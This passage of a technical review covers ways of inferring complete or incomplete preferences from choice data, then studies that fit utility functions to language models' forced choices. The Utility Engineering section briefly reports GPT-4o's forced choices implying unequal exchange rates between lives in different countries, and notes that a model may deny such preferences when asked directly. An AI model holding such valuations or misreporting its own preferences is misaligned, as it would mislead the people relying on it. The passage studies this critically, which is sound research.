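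Chambers and colleagues solve this problem by fixing the scale in advance. They let the prizes be sums of money between two limits, give the smallest sum a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1, and assume that the agent never ranks a prospect below one that it dominates. For a large family of models, the utilities then converge whenever the preferences do. One of these models describes an agent who has a set of beliefs and values each act at its lowest expected utility over that set. Agents of this kind who make similar choices have similar sets of beliefs, so a large enough experiment can approximate the set. The result still depends on the Caution axiom.

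For the agent who values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent, they show that the certainty equivalents converge, but not that the set of utilities that generates them does.

With noisy answers, recovery can be slow. Chambers and colleagues bound the error of the estimated utility, with probability 1 − δ, by

C(K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D),

where n is the number of choices and C and K are constants. V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of questions for which the class of preferences can fit every possible pattern of answers, and the bound is useful only if V is finite. If the options are bundles of d goods and the utilities have bounded slopes, D equals d. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many choices for two goods and 64 times as many for three. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and an actual estimate may improve faster.

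### Testing for an incomplete preference

These results assume that the observer fits complete preferences. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, study how to test whether choices fit an incomplete preference when the analyst cannot choose the menus. They find that the test becomes computationally hard and may require an infinite dataset.

Checking menu choices for contradictions can take much more computation when preferences may be incomplete. Suppose an agent accepts a and b from a menu and rejects c. If her preferences are complete, both a and b are better than c, and a computer can quickly check such rankings from all the menus for contradictions. If her preferences may be incomplete, the analyst learns only that at least one of a and b is better than c. Twenty such menus allow 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to pick one better option for each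 rejected one, and each way may contradict different choices in the data. Pairwise choices avoid this difficulty because only one option can be better than the rejected one.

When a menu is infinite, a finite dataset can be too small to refute the hypothesis that a preference explains an agent's choices. Suppose she rejects y from a menu that also contains x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on without end, and accepts everything else. Under the hypothesis, some xᵢ must be better than y. But whenever the analyst offers her y and a single xᵢ, she accepts both, which rules out that xᵢ. After any finite number of these pairs, an untested option could still be better than y, so refuting the hypothesis requires her choices from all of the infinitely many pairs.

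Cajueiro and Ribeiro also provide a toolkit for records that may show only some of the options a person would accept, and use it to compare the complete and incomplete models on three existing experiments. The incomplete model can never fit worse than the complete one, because it includes every complete preference as a special case. A better fit is therefore evidence of incompleteness only if the improvement is larger than the model's extra flexibility would produce by chance.

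### What pairwise frequencies leave out

An agent may also choose differently when she faces the same pair again, and people differ from one another. A common model of both is a probability distribution over complete rankings, with one ranking drawn for each choice. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks when an analyst can distinguish several preferences from a single preference with errors. The proposed method keeps both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices small, and can recover the exact number of preferences.

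Pairwise frequencies don't identify the distribution even when nobody makes errors. Write abc for the ranking that puts a first and c last, and compare two even mixtures:

| Mixture | a over b | a over c | b over c | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half abc, half cba | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | a or c, half the time each |
| Half bac, half cab | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | b or c, half the time each |

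If a shop that sells all three options dropped b, nobody in the first population would lose their favourite, but half of the second would. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair produces the same pairwise frequencies as either population.

If the mixtures describe the rankings that an undecided person might adopt, her pairwise choices still identify her judgments, which are the comparisons she makes the same way every time. Neither mixture contains any such comparisons. But an observer who sees only pairwise choices cannot tell which rankings she might adopt, or what she would choose from three options.

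### Choices from three options

Choices from all three options supply the missing information. The ranking abc has the probability

P(abc) = P(b chosen from b and c) − P(b chosen from all three).

Option b beats c in three rankings (abc, bac and bca) and comes first in two of them (bac and bca), so the probability that b beats c minus the probability that b comes first is the probability of abc. This difference is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 for the first mixture and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for the second. The same formula, with the options relabelled, gives the probability of each of the other rankings.

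With four options, choice frequencies from every menu no longer identify the distribution of preferences. An even mixture of abcd and badc gives the same frequencies on every menu as an even mixture of abdc and bacd. In both, people choose a and b equally often when both are offered, always choose either one over c and d, and choose c and d equally often when only those two are offered. The mixtures differ only in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, which cannot be inferred from single choices. Identification therefore requires an assumption about the distribution.

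Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study the correlated probit model, in which the options' utilities follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. They prove that for any such distribution over three or more options, infinitely many others give the same pairwise choice frequencies. They also prove that choices from sets of three options identify the distribution, up to a common scale and shifts that affect all options equally.

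In an old example, commuters choose between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. Each option's utility has the same average and a variance of 1. If the three utilities are independent, each option wins half of its pairwise choices and a third of the choices from all three. Now suppose the two buses' utilities have a correlation of 0.9, because people who like one usually like the other. Each option still wins half of its pairwise choices, but the train now wins about 45% of the choices from all three and each bus about 27.5%. A planner with only pairwise data could not tell which forecast to use.

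The identification proof for three options goes roughly as follows.

1. *Pairs give ratios.* The chance that one option beats another depends only on the average difference between their utilities, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Doubling both leaves the chance unchanged.
2. *Triples give correlations.* Once the ratios are known, the chance that one option beats both of the others rises with the correlation between its two utility differences. The observed frequency therefore fixes the correlation.
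3. *The differences form a triangle.* The difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. We can therefore treat the three standard deviations as the sides of a triangle whose angles depend on the correlations. The angles fix its shape, and the ratios from the first step then give the average differences.

With more options, triangles that share a side fix each other's scale. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an efficient estimator for this case. The number of triples it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, instead of the cube, and they prove that its performance is close to the best possible. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences*, they presented the work at a machine-learning conference in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, and the data can come from many people each ranking three items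 or from a combination of best-of-three and best-of-two choices.

These correlations describe how preferences vary, which is different from incomparability. The normal distributions in the theorem give every ranking some probability, so no option is chosen over another every time. An observer who inferred a ranking only from unanimous choices would therefore conclude that no two options are ranked.

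Without triples, an analyst has to bring in outside information. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) does this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. It ties the correlation between two models to their lineage and the similarity of their answers, which it measures before looking at any votes. The paper gives three estimates of how much more decisive votes are between related models. Converting these estimates to correlations requires assuming a correlation between unrelated models, which the votes cannot identify. If that correlation is 0, the estimates correspond to correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 between related models. If it is 0.3, they correspond to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

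### Bounds from upper and lower utilities

Random-ranking models assume that each person has a complete ranking at the moment of choice. Beresteanu and Rigotti drop this assumption and accept less precise answers. In their model, each person has a lower and an upper utility for each option, and prefers x to y if the lower utility of x exceeds the upper utility of y. If their utility intervals for x and y overlap, the person may choose either option, and the model has no rule for which one.

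Suppose 60% of a population chooses x over y. Everyone who prefers x is in that 60%, but some or all of that 60% may be unable to rank the options. The share who prefer x is therefore between 0 and 60%, and the share who prefer y is between 0 and 40%. With more than two options, further inequalities can narrow these ranges.

An instrument, something that affects choices but not preferences, also narrows the range of preferences consistent with the data. Suppose a candidate in a two-way race gets 52% of the vote when listed first on the ballot and 48% when listed second, in otherwise identical precincts. At most 48% of voters can prefer her, since those who do would vote for her in either position. Her opponent also gets 48% when listed second, so at most 48% can prefer the opponent. At least 4% therefore have no strict preference between the two.

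Beresteanu and Rigotti apply these ideas to two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court in Lorain County. Ohio varies the order of candidates by precinct, and the ballots for these races did not show party affiliation. More than 20% of those who went to the polls did not vote in these races, and the bounds allow for the missing choices. Beresteanu and Rigotti narrow the bounds by assuming that partisan voters consider only their own party's candidate. They find that ballot order has a noticeable but small effect on the bounds.

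A ballot-order effect shows that some votes do not come from a fixed strict ranking, but either indifferent or undecided voters could cause it. Beresteanu and Rigotti follow the usual practice of assuming that exact indifference has zero probability. This assumption is plausible for voters who have studied the candidates, but less so for those who know nothing about either. Careless voters who tick the first name would also produce the effect.

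The interval model cannot represent some judgments that a set of utilities can. The consumer of beer and wine prefers 4 cans and 11 bottles to 3 cans and 10 bottles. If the counts are his two utilities, the first bundle's interval runs from 4 to 11 and the second's from 3 to 10. These overlap, so the model leaves the bundles unranked. This problem does not affect the simple bounds for two options, because they require only that nobody chooses an option when a better one is available.

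Incomplete preferences also make the effect of a campaign harder to predict. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 prefer candidate A, 30 prefer B, and 40 are undecided. If 25 of the undecided voters happen to vote for A, she gets 55 votes. A campaign then persuades 10 of the 40 to prefer A. If only 10 of the other 30 now vote for her, her total falls to 50. If preferences were complete, making A more attractive could not reduce her total, so an observer who assumes completeness might wrongly conclude that the campaign made her less attractive.

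### Indifference and conflict as separate states

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si model two reasons why a person might have no decisive answer. Their example is someone deciding what an automated vehicle should do when it cannot spare everyone. Her priorities include saving as many people as possible and protecting her family. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, no priority gives her a reason to spare either, and she is indifferent. If it is between her mother and a thousand strangers, two strong priorities oppose each other, and she is in conflict.

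The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from pairwise choices, gives each option a score and makes the chance of choosing an option depend only on the difference in scores. Suppose saving more people adds 3 points to the strangers' score and family adds 3 points to the mother's. The difference is zero, as it is for the sandwich and the bag, so the model predicts an even split in both cases. If we add one point to one side in either case, it predicts a 73% chance of choosing that side. The small-improvement test therefore can't distinguish indifference from conflict within this model, although a conflicted person might be just as torn after the improvement. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley–Terry and related models correspond exactly to a special case of their framework in which the distinction between indifference and conflict doesn't affect behaviour.

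Some priorities concern a whole decision rule instead of single cases. For example, someone who wants the vehicle not to harm protected groups disproportionately can't say what it should do in one accident without knowing what it does in others. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot identify the priorities that depend most strongly on other cases, even if the learner knows that such priorities may exist.

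For priorities that do apply case by case, they simulate people who settle undecided cases in ways the learner does not expect, such as following one priority first, leaning towards one side or choosing at random. The learner's accuracy falls a lot on some measures and modestly on others. When the simulated people can report indecision, the learner needs considerably fewer questions, even if a report doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict. A forced answer shows which side of a boundary a case is on, while a report of indecision also shows that the case is near the boundary. The reduction may be smaller with real people, since the experiments with "I don't know" suggest that such reports depend partly on the instructions.

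### Learning from "incomparable" as an answer

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert report equivalence and incomparability separately. The expert compares two recorded runs of a system, such as a self-driving car, and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. A learning algorithm then tries to infer how each run scores on several objectives, such as speed and safety.

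Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's advantage on each of two objectives. In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- First better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equivalent: α
- Incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The numbers α and β represent the expert's general readiness to give the last two answers, and γ represents sensitivity to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = √2, the model gives these probabilities:

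| Advantages (δ₁, δ₂) | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| (3, −3) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 98.8% |
| (3, 3) | 84.2% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

A forced-choice model that used only the sum of the advantages would predict an even split for both of the first two rows.

Allowing the expert to answer "incomparable" makes fitting harder. That answer fits (3, −3) and (−3, 3) equally well, but their average, (0, 0), fits it badly. Software that improves its estimate step by step can therefore get stuck on an explanation that isn't the best. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with sensible limiting behaviour and at least two objectives has this problem. For the best-fitting explanation, their bound on the error in predicting the expert's answers shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.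 If the software gets stuck, the bound has an additional term that doesn't shrink and is larger when the expert answers "incomparable" more often.

A learner can predict the answers well without having found the objectives. The answers identify the sum of the two objectives, but they identify the gap between them only up to scale, because tripling every gap and dividing γ by three leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the first run's advantages on the two objectives are (3, 1), it is better on both, with a sum of 4 and a gap of 2. Tripling the gap while keeping the sum gives (5, −1), which makes the first run worse on the second objective. So even with unlimited answers, the learner can't tell whether the first run is better on both objectives or on only one.

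With three or more objectives, the ambiguity is worse because a continuum of different objectives fits the same answers, even if the learner knows γ. For example, advantages of (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 2.5, 2.5) have the same sum and the same spread, so they have the same probabilities under the model. Yet only in the first case is one run better on every objective. Drago and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how many objectives there are. Finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a finite incomplete ranking is computationally hard, and so is deciding whether three are enough.

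They suggest setting γ at least as high as its true value, which shrinks the estimated gaps. With two objectives, any behaviour that maximises a weighted average of the estimated objectives then also maximises some weighted average of the true ones. However, the learner may miss behaviours that heavily favour one objective. In other methods they cite, the expert answers questions about each objective separately. Those answers could show whether the advantages are (3, 1) or (5, −1), but the expert would have to judge speed and safety one at a time.

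## Fitting utilities to language models' forced choices

Most researchers who infer a language model's preferences from its choices fit one utility function to the answers. They allow for noise, but a single utility function ranks every pair of options, so the fitted preference is always complete. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 23 models, all released by the end of 2024, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

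### The standard procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. *Write the outcomes.* Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.
2. *Ask for a choice.* The prompt presents two outcomes as options A and B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to answer with only "A" or "B".
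3. *Swap and repeat.* The model answers ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other. The share of the 20 answers that go to each outcome estimates the choice probability.
4. *Select the pairs.* The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, of which the researchers used 8,965. They started with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then added pairs with similar utilities whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.
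5. *Fit a utility with noise.*
6. *Test the fit.* The utilities should predict choices from pairs that played no part in the fitting.

For the fifth step, Mazeika and colleagues used a model that goes back to L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

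P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the main alternative, the formula for outcomes with scores θ(x) and θ(y) is

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y)))).

Thurstone's model is more flexible because some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others.

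The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with the models' scores on a standard knowledge test. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Large models' choices are therefore more structured than random answers would be.

It is less clear what the choices are about because, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, the prompt leaves the starting point open. A model that treats cancer as already cured might place little value on the outcome "cancer has been cured", however much it values the cure.

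### Why decisiveness is not completeness

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how decisive each model was. If a model chooses one outcome of a pair in 90% of its answers, its confidence for that pair is 90%, and they averaged this figure over all the pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3% and the random answerer 58.7%. (The random answerer scores above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. On average, the more frequent side comes up 58.8% of the time.)

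They treated average confidence as a proxy for completeness, and in the first version of the paper a caption called its rise with model size "a form of preference completeness". But by their own definition, a complete preference may contain ties. Decisiveness and completeness are therefore different properties, and an agent can have either without the other:

| Judgment | How the agent answers | Average confidence | Complete? |
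|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every pair strictly | Picks the better outcome | 100% | Yes |
| Finds all outcomes equally good | Tosses a coin | About 59% | Yes |
| Finds all outcomes equally good | Picks the first in the alphabet | 100% | Yes |
| Cannot rank any pair | Picks the first in the alphabet | 100% | No |
| Cannot rank any pair | Tosses a coin | About 59% | No |

The alphabetical agents would also pass the other tests. Their choices contain no cycles, and a single utility function fits them perfectly.

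GPT-4o did not follow such a superficial rule. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the wording, punctuation and labels, and inserted them into long records of software work. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions. Such tests can rule out tie-breaking rules that depend on the form of the question, but not rules that depend on its meaning. A model with several conflicting criteria could settle every undecided case by averaging the criteria, and its answers would stay the same in every language.

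An even split is just as ambiguous. Thurstone's model gives the two outcomes equal means whether the language model is indifferent, undecided or confused by the question.

The Thurstonian model can also represent incomparability as noise. The consumer of beer and wine ranks x above y but cannot rank z against either. Suppose a language model answers as this consumer would, and chooses with equal probability between options the consumer cannot rank. If the utilities of x, z and y have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.2, 10 and 0.2, Thurstone's formula predicts that the language model almost always chooses x over y, and chooses x over z and z over y 52% of the time. This fit is nearly perfect, but the means place z between x and y, a ranking the consumer doesn't hold. An unusually large variance could therefore indicate incomparability, although an outcome with a confusing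 description might have one too.

The difference matters when researchers calculate exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving various numbers of lives in different countries, and for each country they fitted a utility of the form a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and they observed that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. The ratio describes a pattern in GPT-4o's forced choices, which is worrying in itself if someone lets the model make such decisions. But the procedure would return an exact ratio even if the model had no judgment about most of these trades, just as forcing the woman with two job offers to choose would put an exact price on her shorter commute.

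### When a position habit looks like indifference

Language models often favour a position or a label. When GPT-4o gave no firm answer across both orders, it tended to say "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to say "B". If a model answers "A" all 20 times, ten in each order, each outcome is chosen ten times. After averaging, this fixed habit looks the same as an evenly split series of coin tosses.

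Mazeika and colleagues argue that when the format doesn't allow a tie, models express indifference by giving the same letter whichever option is listed first. In their example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but made a definite choice when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000. They also show that averaging over the two orders improves the utilities' predictions for a wide range of models.

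The improvement doesn't show that the models were indifferent, because averaging helps whenever the habit is unrelated to the value of the outcomes. Suppose a model's score for x is 1 higher than its score for y, and being listed first adds 5 to an outcome's score. Without the habit, the model would choose x 73% of the time. With it, the model chooses x 99.8% of the time when x comes first and 1.8% when x comes second. The average is 50.8%, and 20 answers are too few to distinguish this from an even split. The procedure would report a tie even though the model mildly prefers x.

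The car example is better evidence, since it suggests that the habit determines the answer only in close cases. But the options in close cases may also be incomparable. To apply the small-improvement test, an experimenter could repeat the question at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000. If GPT-4o prefers more money but still answered "A" in both orders each time, indifference could not explain all the answers. Incomparability could explain them, and so could a position habit strong enough to hide small differences in value. To tell these two explanations apart, the experimenter would have to improve the car as well as the money, as with a person who cannot notice small differences.

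Recording the results for the two orders separately would at least distinguish a habit of choosing by position from random choice. If the model satisfies compatibility, a choice that changes when the order is reversed also rules out strict preference, but not indifference or incomparability.

### Reading preferences from token probabilities

With some models, a researcher doesn't need to collect repeated answers. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a score u, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws token i with probability

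P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where τ is a setting called temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that this is exactly the formula of a standard random utility model, with the logits as utilities. Economists normally have to estimate such utilities from choices, but when a model's internal computations are open to inspection, they can read the logits of "A" and "B" directly.

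The formula also implies that a model's decisiveness depends on the temperature, which the experimenter sets. If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1, and we ignore all other tokens, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperatures close to zero, even a tiny difference produces the same answer every time. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most experiments and found that the mean utilities hardly changed at other temperatures. The ranking can therefore be stable even though average confidence varies with temperature.

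*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* applies the method to investments. Each asset has an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ. The paper assumes that an asset's utility is μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ² and β measures aversion to risk. In one illustrative question, asset A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and asset B has 12% and 20%. With returns written as fractions, R is 0.0125 for A and 0.0544 for B, so B is better only if β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. All twelve models in the study were averse to risk, but to different degrees.

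The method always gives each model a single β. If a model's judgments allowed any β from 1 to 2, the model could not rank these two assets, because B is better at 1 and A is better at 2. Even then, the difference between the two labels' logits would be defined. Observing the logits removes sampling error, but it shows only how strongly the model leans towards each answer, and that lean may come from a tie-breaking rule.

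The paper's "completeness index" is the probability that the next token is one of the labels on the menu, so it doesn't measure whether the model's preferences are complete. The index is 98% whether a model gives "A" and "B" probabilities of 49% each or 97% and 1%. The paper itself describes the condition as menu adherence. A high index shows that the model follows the instruction to answer with a label, which it can do without being able to rank the options. A low index doesn't show that the model can't compare them, because its reply might start with "I can't decide" but might also start with "Option" and then name one.

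Two of the paper's other tests are more useful here. One offers the same asset under both labels, so any difference between the logits measures position or label bias. The other adds a third asset that is worse than the original two and checks whether their relative odds change. The models did worst on these two tests, although they nearly always ranked assets consistently and rejected dominated ones. The strength of their preferences varied, but the order of two assets was fairly stable, so changes of presentation reversed choices only near indifference. An observer who kept only the rankings that hold under every presentation would therefore lose mainly close pairs.

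### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking with independent noise can explain language models' choices at all. They put four kinds of question to seven models with publicly available parameters:

- Which of two US cities has the larger population?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?
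- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a self-driving car sacrifice?

The last kind comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable accidents. Each task had 50 items, and every model compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders and under four wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write p_ij for the probability of choosing i over j. If p_ij and p_jk are both at least one half, then

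p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk).

If i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i should beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. This condition holds whenever each item has one fixed score and all items have independent noise with the same distribution. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from the condition and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 datasets simulated from a single ranking. The simulations used each item's average win rate against the others in place of its unknown score, an approximation that works best when the scores are not too spread out.

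Chawla and colleagues rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess shortfall remained when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so changes in wording or order did not explain the result. The size of the excess varied a lot. Its median was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where a single ranking still describes the choices very well.

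Chawla and colleagues count Thurstone's model among those the test rules out, but this is correct only if all items are equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose three items have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.2 and 0.2. The first beats the second 54% of the time and the second beats the third almost always, but the first beats the third only 58% of the time. This violates the condition even though there is only one ranking. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is stronger evidence against Thurstone's model, unless it is due to sampling error. In that model, the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so majority choices cannot form a cycle.

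As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws one of them for each answer. Component k has a weight π_k, a score θ_ik for each item i, and a probability α_k of ignoring the scores and choosing at random. The probability of choosing i over j is

p_ij = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))].

They allowed up to five components and summarised the weights by an effective number, exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k). Two equally weighted components give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. On the moral dilemmas, the estimates were:

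| Source of the choices | Effective number of components |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| People | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

The fitting software did not converge properly for Qwen 2.5 14B. When Chawla and colleagues tested the fits on pairs they had held back, the mixture predicted the choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

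Several components need not reflect several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 for city populations, a question with one correct ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41%, but forty-first in its dominant component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Similar confusion about what a moral question describes could also produce extra components in moral choices. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

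### From components to an incomplete preference

An observer could derive an incomplete preference from the fitted components by treating their scores as a multi-utility representation, which keeps only the rankings that all components share. Chawla and colleagues do not take this step, but their results for people illustrate it. One component, with a weight of 59%, gives high scores to children and pregnant women and low scores to executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26%, scores law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above children. These two components rank a child and an executive in opposite orders, so the incomplete preference leaves that pair unranked. Gemma 4 31B has only one component, so its preference would be complete.

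This definition ignores the weights, so a component that produces 1% of the answers can remove a ranking as easily as one that produces 60%. The number of components therefore matters a lot. On average, two unrelated rankings agree on half of all pairs, while five agree on only one pair in sixteen. If the fitting procedure adds a component that isn't there, the observer may miss many of the language model's rankings.

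Chawla and colleagues tested their procedure on artificial data generated from their own mixture model. It recovered the parameters well with a few components but less well with five, especially for components with low weights. It also failed when there were many components with similar scores, and when random choices dominated. DeepSeek-R1 14B's figure of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so it is safer to conclude that no small number of rankings fits the model's choices than that the model has five identifiable rankings. Chawla and colleagues also note that correlated noise could produce the same pattern as several components, and that they have no independent evidence for the components they found. Since pairwise frequencies alone generally don't identify a mixture of rankings, the results depend on the assumed logistic curve and the chosen prior distributions.

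Chawla and colleagues include the random-choice parameter α because language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. A separate problem is that α covers two reasons for picking at random. A model might judge two people's claims to be equal, or it might be unable to weigh them. The mixture can also produce an even split without α, either because the options score equally or because two components of equal weight favor opposite options.

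Within a component, α is also the same for all pairs. If α is 0.2, a language model chooses the higher-scoring item in a pair with a score difference of 3 with a probability of 86% instead of 95%. If the model chooses one item over another 99% of the time in just one pair, the average α cannot exceed 0.02. A model that chooses at random in hard dilemmas but answers easy ones firmly will therefore have a low α, and the mixture can fit its random choices only with equal scores or opposing components. So α doesn't show why a model chooses at random or for which pairs. To find out, an experimenter would need response formats that allow ties or abstention.

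### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

A utility function that fits a model's choices very well may still be only weakly related to what the model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains: the religion of people saved, the species of animals saved, the nationality of people saved, and political policies. Across the 28 fits, the utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

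They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for the preferred outcomes should have won more often.

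Over 8,400 pairs of texts, they won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Other changes to the prompt had clear effects:

| Comparison | Wins for the text written under the first condition | Combinations of model and task with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to perform well or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
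| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or no sponsor | 40.5% | Not applicable |

The models could therefore write better texts, and the judges could tell the difference. The last comparison suggests that the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund, although training to resist harmful requests may explain the drop in quality. The confidence interval is consistent with a small incentive effect, but not with one close to the effect of a direct instruction.

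Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences have incentive value or affect behaviour in other contexts. Their experiment supports the claim about incentives well, but it's less clear that the utilities have no influence on other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model chooses or recommends in other situations, but not how well it performs tasks.

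For an observer who wants to identify a cognitive preference, the result is evidence against treating the fitted utility as a goal that guides everything the model does, but the model may still judge some outcomes better than others. A translator may think one charity better than another and still translate equally well for both, because she always does her best or doubts that the prize is real. We could infer her judgments from the quality of her work only by assuming that she works harder for what she judges better, while inferring them from forced choices requires a different assumption, compatibility. High accuracy on held-out pairs supports neither assumption, because it shows only that the model answers one kind of question in a regular way.

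Asking a model to describe its preferences may be an unreliable check on the fitted utility. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' descriptions with their decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probabilities of the unknown facts and for a decision, then estimated the penalties for different errors that would best explain the decisions. Many models were fairly coherent, but they had significant weaknesses in describing the preferences their decisions implied and in adopting other preferences on request. When a model's description disagrees with the fitted utility, the observer needs further evidence to decide whether either one describes the model's judgments.

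## Testing language models for incomparability

Experimenters often let human subjects give a response such as "I don't know" instead of choosing an option, and some researchers now do the same with language models. Many models often give this response, but incomparability is only one of several possible reasons.

### Letting models answer "Equal" or "Depends"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and protection. They measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values should generally take priority, covering every pair in both orders and in five wordings. They inferred revealed preferences from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas where an AI system has to take one of two actions. Choosing to report a lie, for example, counts as a win for truthfulness over the values that support hiding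 it. Each method produces a ranking of the 16 values. Spearman's correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In the forced version, the model must pick one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it can also answer "Equal" or "Depends". On the questions about values, these neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. On the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still picked an action most of the time, while variants of Mistral-3-8B nearly always gave neutral answers. Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal" about 70% of the time.

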